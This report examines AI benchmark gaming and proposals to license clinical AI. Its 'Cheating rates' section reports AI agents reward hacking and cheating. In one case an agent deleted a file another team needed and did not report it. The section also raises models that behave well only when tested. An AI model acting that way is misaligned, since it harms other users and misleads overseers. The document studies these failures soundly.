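The site finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. Excluding ties, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%.

Measuring such small leads takes many votes. A rating's standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and still about 6 points after 3,000.

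### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and publish a rating only for the one they preferred. It traced 27 such versions tested in the first three months of 2025 to Meta and 10 to Google, but none to an academic lab. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

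Choosing the highest-rated of many versions inflates the reported rating, just as reporting the best of several runs inflates a benchmark score. If 27 versions were equally good and each received 1,000 votes, the highest rating would be about 22 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead would be genuine.

The researchers tried this themselves by entering the same Cohere model twice under different labels. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

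Private testing also gives developers more data, because they can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Old prompts are useful for preparing models because visitors often ask the same things. In a sample from December 2024, 7.3% of the prompts appeared again word for word in January 2025.

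*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much data from Chatbot Arena could help a model by training three copies of a small one, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. It compared the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, with another AI model as the judge. Against a fixed opponent, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the two copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one trained without it. This looks like gaming, although the copies may also have become better at conversation in ways that MMLU doesn't measure.

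### The Llama 4 episode

Meta did its private testing just before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, an experimental version of one model, Maverick, ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed the public version would be the same. The public version gave shorter answers, without the lively style and emoji that voters had seen.

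LMArena concluded that Meta's version seemed to have been tuned to win human approval. Meta could have done this without seeing any questions in advance, just by knowing what voters tend to like. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves, and it changed its rules.

### LMArena's reply and its current rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. LMArena estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. A simple calculation for 50 equally good versions gives about 14 points, so the estimate is plausible. LMArena also rejects a simulation by Singh and colleagues that showed a gain of about 100 points, because the size of that gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary in quality, which the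 researchers chose. That objection is fair, but if four models can fit within 17 points, a gain of 11 can still move a model up a couple of places.

The two sides also disagree about the model that Cohere entered twice. LMArena points out that the margins of error for the two ratings overlap, so the ratings are not evidence of a difference in quality. Singh and colleagues knew there was no difference, but they worried that a company allowed to publish only the higher rating would have gained four places by luck.

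LMArena objects that the training experiment measured gains on ArenaHard, which has fixed prompts and no human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate almost perfectly with the Arena's. But that correlation holds for models in general, and a model trained on Arena data might gain less with human voters, so nobody knows how large the gain would be on the live site.

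LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for. But a company that can afford to build 27 versions gains more from this rule than a university that can afford to build one.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. If a developer tested a model privately, the model's rating is preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after release. This helps because a version that won through lucky votes is unlikely to be as lucky again. For an early release on the site, the developer must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will sell, and the site removes the model if the two differ.

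Developers can still test several versions privately and learn each one's rating, whereas the Ladder would show them only clear improvements. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every private result and to limit each developer to, for example, three versions at a time, but the current rules include neither measure.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

Software benchmarks can check answers automatically, so they don't depend on voters' tastes. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) notes that AI companies love to list SWE-bench scores in their launch announcements, and welcomes a set of results the companies had not produced themselves.

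That same month, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed to solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular name for a new function, and so rejected working fixes. Others checked for features that the description did not include.

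About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Small gains near the top could therefore come from guessing or remembering unstated details. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that setting, which came from a later version of the software.

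OpenAI looked for contamination by having another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description. Models can also find answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved problems in the benchmark using information they would not have had in a realistic setting.

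OpenAI instead recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of these problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken problems, some of which had tests that accepted incomplete fixes.

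People who needed a number switched to the next one available, as they did when they moved from Step 1 to Step 2 CK. Reporting only a pass or fail on SWE-bench Verified would not have repaired its tests or removed its answers from the training data.

### Cheating rates and consistency

On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

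The table gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last two columns show what readers would see if Gray Swan reported only whether each agent stayed under a limit of 5% or 10%.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | 5% limit | 10% limit |
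|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Pass | Pass |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | Fail | Pass |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | Fail | Fail |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | Fail | Fail |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | Fail | Fail |

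If results were reported only as pass or fail against a 5% limit, a buyer couldn't tell that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, or that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than three times as often as Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The two Claude models would also pass by less than one percentage point, and because there were only 25 scenarios, a slightly different set might have made them fail.

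A limit of zero would be even less informative. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. If any cheating meant a fail, every model would have received the same result.

Gray Swan keeps its tracker's test items private and publishes every result, so developers can't easily train on the items or hide a bad score. They might still teach a model to recognise this kind of test and behave well only when tested. The tracker is too new to show whether they will.

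What a benchmark counts can matter as much as whether it reports a score or a pass. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they scored 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%.

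Some drop is inevitable, because a model that gets each question right 97% of the time would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time if its errors were independent. But someone who relies on a model to do the same simple job every day needs to know the lower figure. All five models would pass if a licence required 95% on single tries, but all would fail if it required 95% on the consistency measure.

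The results probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. They have published about a fifth of the questions and held back the rest.

### If evaluators published only pass or fail

Pass/fail reporting would suit some of these evaluations better than others. Gray Swan could choose a limit on cheating and defend it, much as a licensing committee defends a pass mark. The Arena would find this harder because its ratings only compare models with one another. A minimum rating of 1,400 would not correspond to any level of competence, and requiring a top-ten finish would impose a quota.

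Where a pass mark made sense, it would remove some reasons for gaming. A developer whose model had passed would gain nothing from testing 27 versions to find an extra 22 points. But this works only if buyers can't get the scores elsewhere, and companies with good scores want buyers to see them.

### Unravelling

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained in 1981 why it is hard to keep such information private. Suppose that product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that sellers know the quality of their own products and can prove it for free. If nobody publishes anything, buyers assume that every product is worth 50, so sellers with products above 50 gain by publishing. The remaining products then average 25, so sellers above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until everyone except the very worst has published and buyers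 treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

Medical students can't set off this process with Step 1 because the NBME doesn't release their numerical scores, so a student who would have scored 250 can't prove it. AI developers, however, can run any public benchmark themselves. If SWE-bench's organisers had switched to pass/fail, a company that scored 80.9% could still have published its score, and buyers would have wondered why a rival reported only a pass.

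Unravelling depends on conditions that AI companies only partly meet. Buyers have to believe the published results, but a company can report its best run or choose the settings that give it the highest score. Buyers also have to know that a silent company has a result to hide. There are so many benchmarks that buyers can infer little from silence about one of them, and a company can publish only those on which it leads.

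Companies may even keep quiet about good news. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) shows that when buyers have some information of their own, the weakest sellers with good news have the most reason to disclose it, so disclosing it can make a seller look bad. Sellers may therefore withhold good news if the standard is easy, but they all disclose it if the standard is hard enough or finely graded enough. On this theory, a leading AI company might not advertise that it had passed a basic licensing test, but it would still advertise its scores on hard benchmarks.

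People can stop unravelling by agreeing not to disclose. Students at some US business schools have kept their grades from employers, and Harvard Business School for a time required applicants to agree to this before enrolling. A regulator could similarly ban developers from publishing their scores as a condition of an AI licence. The ban would have to cover every public benchmark, though, and anyone else with access to the model could still run the tests and publish the results.

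A regulator could more easily suppress scores on its own held-out test. Developers would not have the questions, so they could not prove how far above the pass mark their systems scored. They would probably compete on public benchmarks instead, but those scores would not determine who got a licence.

### The case for coarse certificates

Even certifiers who want to inform the public often report less than they know. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) explains that they do this because many certificates are voluntary and cost something to obtain. If a certifier publishes exact scores, a seller of middling quality may decide that certification isn't worth the cost. A pass puts that seller in the same group as better ones, so the seller is more likely to apply.

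In their main example, quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose certification costs a seller as much as a 40-point drop in buyers' estimate of its quality. If the certifier reports exact scores, only sellers above 80 apply. Buyers assume that uncertified products average 40, so a seller at 80 gains 40 points by proving its quality, which just covers the cost. Buyers learn only that the other four fifths of sellers are below 80.

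If the certifier reports only a pass at 50, everyone above 50 applies. Buyers estimate certified products at 75 and uncertified ones at 25, so a pass is worth 50 points. The average squared error in buyers' estimates falls from about 427 to 208. It falls further, to about 107, if the certifier reports a pass for sellers between 40 and 80 and exact scores for those above. In this example, exact scores beat simple pass/fail once certification costs less than about 31 points.

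The argument depends on sellers being able to choose whether to be certified. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory ones did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, but the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost.

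Applied to AI, this favours pass/fail certificates for voluntary safety audits that are expensive or require a company to reveal secrets. It doesn't extend to a compulsory licence, which developers would have to apply for anyway, or to evaluators who can test a publicly available model without its developer's help. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also assume that quality is fixed and that the certifier measures it perfectly, so their analysis doesn't include gaming.

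Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, make a different case for coarse grades. They model students who care mainly about their rank and conclude that coarse grades such as A, B and C often make these students work harder than exact scores do. When one student is much stronger than another, the stronger one ranks first on exact scores whether or not either of them works. With coarse grades, a strong student who makes little effort may get the same grade as a weaker one who works hard, so both have more reason to work.

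AI companies care about rank, and when they are closely matched, as the leading ones often are, exact scores already give them a strong reason to compete. More effort is also not always better, because a company can put it into training on Arena prompts as easily as into building a better model.

### What buyers and researchers would lose

Buyers often have to weigh quality against price. A company choosing an agent to work on its files might accept a cheating rate of 4% from a cheaper model but not 18%, and another company might set a different limit, so a single pass mark can't serve both. Without published figures, each buyer would have to run its own tests, which most small companies can't afford.

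Researchers need scores to follow progress. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only pass/fail results had been published, with a pass mark of 50%, outsiders would have seen a single change from fail to pass, and could not have seen how fast the models were improving before and after it.

Detailed results also help outsiders catch gaming and bad tests. OpenAI began to doubt SWE-bench Verified after gains in the top score slowed to six points in six months, and Singh and colleagues relied partly on ratings and vote records that LMArena had made public. To weaken the race for rank, an evaluator could publish a pass or fail at launch and the exact scores a year later, when most buyers would have moved on to newer models. Researchers could still check the evaluator's work then, but buyers would have to choose without the scores.

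## AI models on medical licensing questions

Most AI leaderboards have no pass mark, but researchers who test models on USMLE-style questions can use the exam's, which is about 60%. In early 2023, a chatbot made news by coming close to that mark. Within months, developers were competing for much higher scores.

### From near the pass mark to 97%

*Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's newly released chatbot on about 350 sample questions from the three Steps. The USMLE programme published these questions after the model's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. The researchers left out questions with images and asked the rest in three ways: word for word, with a request to justify the answer, and without the answer options.

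Whether ChatGPT passed depends on how one treats the replies that the marking doctors called indeterminate. It scored above 60% in six of the nine combinations of exam and format if those replies are excluded, but in only one if they are counted as wrong, as they would be in an exam. On Step 1 questions in their original form, it scored 55.8% with indeterminate replies excluded and 36.1% with them counted as wrong. Kung and colleagues described the overall result as at or near the passing threshold.

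Most later results come from MedQA, a public set of USMLE-style questions that dates from 2020. Its test portion has 1,273 questions, usually with four options each. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on it, about 17 points above the previous best. More than seven of those points came from generating 11 answers to each question and submitting the most common one. Flan-PaLM scored 62.0% on a version with five options per question, so a 60% pass mark is easier to reach on the usual version.

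Google's next medical model, Med-PaLM 2, reached 85% on MedQA in March 2023. *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* repeats the description of that score as "expert doctor level". The comparison was now with experts, who score about 87%.

The table shows how the top scores rose. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) uses the 2023 figures as a baseline. The last two figures come from *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI, and *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026).

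| Date of result | Model | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | PubMedGPT | 50.3% |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 67.6% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.1% |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% |
| April 2026 | o1 | 96.5% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.9% |

These scores also depend on how people run the test. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports a GPT-4 score above 90%, presumably because of different prompting. o1 dates from 2024, so the best score has hardly changed in about two years.

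### Why passing didn't end the competition

Eighty-six of the 95 entries on Vals AI's leaderboard scored above 60%. Vals AI kept testing new models long after passing had become routine and stopped only when almost all recent ones scored over 95%.

Developers had no reason to stop at 60%, because reaching it did not earn them a licence. Buyers and journalists could also still see every model's percentage, unlike a Step 1 score, so each extra point was worth having.

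The percentages are also no longer much use for ranking models. GPT-6.1 Sol got 1,233 of the 1,273 questions right, with a standard error of about half a percentage point, and the top 13 entries on Vals AI's list are within 1.3 points of one another. Some of the remaining errors may reflect faulty questions or answer keys. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested models on MedQA and three other medical benchmarks and found 107 questions that all twelve of their main models missed. They asked a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check the answer keys, and it judged 65 of the 107 keys wrong, outdated or ambiguous, though no doctor confirmed those judgments.

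Evaluators can also disagree about whether a model passes. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.3% at Vals AI but 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests. A gap this large probably reflects differences in how the evaluators asked for and read answers, rather than medical knowledge. Command R+ scored 2.65% at Vals AI, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, and Vals AI notes that the model struggled to give its answers in the required form. A licensing body would have to decide how to ask for and read answers before its pass mark could be meaningful.

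### Changing the options or the wording

A model could score well by reasoning about the patient or by recognising which option looks right. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked the changes, they kept the 68 questions where the new option was correct. A model that works out the original answer and doesn't find it in the list should choose the new option.

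All six models did worse on the altered questions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 from 55 to 29. All six had scored above 60% on the original questions, but three scored below 60% on the altered ones.

The new questions may also be harder for people, since choosing "none" means ruling out every other option. Bedi and colleagues did not give them to doctors or students, so we don't know how much a competent person's score would drop. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, whose scores dropped least, were the only reasoning models in the study. Most leading models now work through a problem before answering, so their scores might drop less than those of the older models.

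Newer models still depend heavily on multiple-choice options. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from 2,576 questions in three benchmarks, including MedQA, and had another AI model compare each free-text answer with the correct one. Average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 24 percentage points. An outside expert, a veterinarian, reviewed 50 of the grading model's decisions and agreed with 49.

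Guessing explains part of the fall, and could account for about six of the 31 points, because a model that knows 76.4% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 82.3%. Some questions also no longer have a single right answer when the options are removed. One MedQA question describes a woman with signs of cystic fibrosis and asks which of four statements about a complication of vitamin deficiency is most likely to be true. Without the statements, a model could name a real complication and still be marked wrong because its answer doesn't match the key.

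How the answers were marked may also matter. In Kung and colleagues' study, where doctors marked the replies, ChatGPT did better without the options on Step 1 and Step 3. The 31-point fall therefore probably overstates how much the models rely on the options, but it is too large to dismiss.

Removing the answer options lowered weaker models' scores more. Developers' larger models led their smaller ones by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them. Multiple-choice tests therefore overstate the ability of the models most likely to be near a pass mark. The two models with special medical training, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options, but MedGemma 4B's loss was close to average on one of the three benchmarks.

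Models were also tested for contamination by being given only the answer options and asked to reconstruct the question. The best models managed this for about a quarter of the questions. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct, compared with 81.0% of the others. Memory may not explain this gap, since easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct. The test may also miss questions that a model has seen but can't reconstruct. Even if the whole gap came from memory, removing it would lower the average multiple-choice score by only about one point.

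Vals AI used GPT-4o to add racial stereotypes to medical licensing questions without changing the right answers, for example by saying that staff perceived a Black patient as hostile. No model did better on these versions. Two models did worse by a statistically significant amount for all five racial groups, and one of them was o1, even though it had the top score on the standard questions. Vals AI did not test the effect of adding irrelevant sentences about something other than race, so some of the drop may come from distraction rather than bias.

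### Answers to patients' questions

Flan-PaLM is an early example of a model that passed the multiple-choice test but gave poor advice. Singhal and colleagues asked it 140 questions of the kind people type into search engines, and clinicians rated its written answers without knowing their source. They judged that only 61.9% of its answers agreed with the scientific consensus and that 29.7% were potentially harmful, compared with 5.7% of answers by other clinicians.

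Google then tuned the model on a few example answers to produce Med-PaLM, and the share of potentially harmful answers fell to 5.9%. Only one clinician rated each answer, so the figures are rough. Still, the improvement came from work on the answers themselves, which the multiple-choice score would have given Google no reason to do.

### The Oxford study

Written answers help only if people ask the right questions and act on the replies. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each scenario should consider.

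The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, one used Command R+, and the fourth used whatever its members chose, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group provided 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the fourth group at choosing a response, and the fourth group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

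The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, far less often than when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Participants then often failed to pick the right suggestion from those they received. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

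Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same ten conditions. The models usually scored above 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the MedQA questions, but its users' success rate was below 20%.

The participants were acting out written scenarios, so they lacked a real patient's worry and a real patient's knowledge of their own body. The models are also old. Better ones might ask more questions and explain their suggestions more clearly, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for users.

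Newer studies suggest that the outcome depends on who uses the model and how its developer set it up. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 medical students in which those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which details matter and can judge a list of suggestions, which the Oxford participants found hard.

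*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App, compared a plain chatbot with two agents that took people through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and about as safe, and the agents' users were more likely to feel prepared. This suggests that better design can fix some of the problems found in the Oxford study. But the study didn't compare the agents with using no AI, and people who feel prepared may still reach the wrong conclusion.

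### Why a pass means less for a model

The USMLE tests whether people know enough medicine, but those who pass it have also trained with patients. According to Kung and colleagues, they have usually spent a year and a half to two years with patients before Step 2 CK, and at least six months as a doctor before Step 3. Teachers have watched them examine people and have had chances to stop those who were careless or dangerous.

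The licensing exam can leave out many abilities because almost anyone who gets through medical school has them. No question tests whether candidates would notice that a patient is too frightened to speak, or would fetch help if someone collapsed. A model can learn to answer exam questions from text alone, so a high score is much weaker evidence that it has these abilities.

The questions also don't test whether a model can gather the information a doctor needs. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that the examiner has assembled and completed the case before the model sees it. Real patients mention some symptoms and forget others, so a doctor has to work out what to ask. Freyer and colleagues add that exam questions are written on the assumption that there is enough information to choose an answer, whereas a real patient's records may not contain enough.

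Doctors who are unsure can consult a colleague, but only if they recognise that they are unsure. Freyer and colleagues tested 13 "decision models", which choose an option and give a probability that it is right. All 13 scored above 60% on MedQA, but among the answers they rated at least 90% likely to be right, the best model got 1.7% wrong and the worst 12.8%. A hospital that knew only that both models had passed would not know which one needed closer checking.

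The Quebec research that linked licensing scores to later quality of care studied doctors, so it can't show that a model's score predicts anything similar. Researchers would have to establish that link separately for models, and the Oxford results are discouraging. In simulated psychiatric consultations, *MentalHospital* (2026) found that medical trainees beat the best specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points on five objective measures of competence. But the best AI models matched or beat experienced clinicians in ratings of expressed empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment. Models seem to have a different mix of strengths from doctors, so a pass mark that works for doctors may miss models' weaknesses.

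### Tests of conversations and safety

Evaluators now have alternatives to exam questions. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, gives models realistic health conversations and grades their next reply against criteria that doctors wrote. A model can gain points for asking about a missing detail or sending someone to hospital, and lose points for unsafe advice. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tests models on 333 tasks that assess more than diagnostic accuracy. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) combines a safety benchmark with a trial in which 101 doctors each worked through six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked.

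These tests come closer to medical practice. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, cite research in which models that did well on MedQA struggled with tasks modelled on medical students' practical exams. Including such tasks in a test can reveal weaknesses that multiple-choice questions miss. But Garcia and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warn that developers can tune models to any benchmark. HealthBench's conversations are public, so developers could tune models to them.

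HealthBench also grades a reply without measuring what a real person would do after reading it. Simulated patients are not a reliable substitute for real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with an AI model playing the patient, the model named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Its results for each scenario also did not predict which conditions people would find hard to identify.

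Bean and colleagues therefore recommend testing medical chatbots with real users before companies release them to the public. This need not be very expensive. They paid each participant £2.25, or about £3,000 in total, not counting the doctors' time and the cost of running the study.

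## Proposals to license clinical AI like clinicians

Since late 2025, several groups have proposed licensing clinical AI much as doctors are licensed, and in August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a related idea. Most of these schemes would add supervised use or clinical testing to an exam, but they are much vaguer about how the exam would work.

### Why medical-device rules fit generative AI badly

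The FDA can regulate software that diagnoses or treats patients as a medical device. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, most of them for one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) explains that this system assumes that a product stays the same after review, that its label can list its uses, and that one manufacturer controls it. But developers update language models often, and the same model can interpret a scan, suggest a dose and counsel a patient. A hospital may also use a product that one company built, another adapted and a third extended with plug-ins.

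Utah already lets AI prescribe some drugs. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe without human sign-off.

### An exam, a residency and a scope of practice

Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, think that independent practice may still be a stretch for AI. They propose a licence modelled partly on those of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. A summary by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the stages:

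1. The model takes "AI national board examinations" in the competencies it will need.
2. It then works under supervision in accredited health systems, which Bressman and colleagues compare to a residency.
3. The licence lists the functions the model may perform, for which patients and how independently.
4. Each health system decides which of those functions to use, monitors the results and can switch the model off.
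5. Every year, someone reruns updated tests on the model, and a licensing board reviews its performance with patients.
6. The board investigates complaints. It can demand a fix or suspend or revoke the licence, and it keeps a public database of the models it has disciplined.

Ideally, a new federal board would run the system. The FDA could still assess models before they reach patients, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle discipline.

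The residency stage would expose problems that exam questions miss, such as patients who leave out important symptoms, but it would be poor at finding rare mistakes. Suppose one patient in 50 needs emergency care. To be 95% confident that a model misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, supervisors would have to watch it handle about 300 of them without a miss, which would take about 15,000 patients. An exam can include as many emergencies as the examiner likes.

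Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* in April 2026 a licence for more independent clinical AI systems. The opening of their article, which appears in the Institute of Medicine of Chicago's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), links the growing shortage of doctors to the growing clinical abilities of language models. Bergman told Penn LDI that tools that speed up doctors can't close the shortage, because the number of doctors still limits how many patients they can see. He said only systems that handle some care with little or no supervision would add capacity.

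Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most of its doctors. A model would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three USMLE Steps and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first licence might let it take medical histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers. The office's certification would bind the states.

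Patel and Blumenthal published a related article in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's description of two recent proposals, apparently theirs and Bergman's. Both would use licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

### A model bill for the states

The Cicero Institute, a US think tank, wants states to issue the licences. It published its first draft law, the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill*, in January 2026 and a revised version in August. The institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would license the company that operates an AI service as a new type of healthcare provider.

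Whether a company needs a licence would depend on the patient's condition and on how independently the AI acts. An AI service that suggests possible diagnoses would be exempt for patients with a chronic illness but would need a licence for patients with a critical condition. One that diagnoses and treats without supervision would always need a licence. A company could start with a provisional licence for two years under state supervision, and the state would have to decide on a complete application within 90 days.

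According to its summary, the bill would require AI to meet or exceed "human safety benchmarks", but the summary doesn't name an exam or a pass mark. It also describes a board that would need a two-thirds vote to restrict what AI may do. The text of the bill, however, makes the board advisory and normally leaves the final decision to the director of the state's licensing division. The governor would appoint the board's nine members, four of them health professionals, and could remove any of them at will. The people who set the standard would therefore be less independent than the committee that sets the USMLE's pass marks.

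Private insurers would have to recognise the new licence, which would make passing more valuable and give companies just below the pass mark more reason to game the test. The Cicero Institute argues that delay also harms patients, because many people wait a long time for care or use unregulated apps. That is a good reason to set a deadline for decisions, but the state would then have only 90 days to spot a bad applicant, so a reliable exam would matter more.

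### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions. According to its web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose any change in policy. The FDA also takes no position on whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that responses to the paper would inform future guidance.

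The paper starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis shows how independently a device acts, from giving information, to directing the user to do something, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other shows how much harm the device could cause if it is wrong. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies apply to the FDA, gives the paper's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, whereas advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though both are only advice. Among devices that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

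Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not move a device to a lower-risk part of the grid. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the user what to do.

A device would then go through what the FDA calls a competency-based assessment. The first part, benchmarking, covers up to ten elements depending on the device's use and risk.

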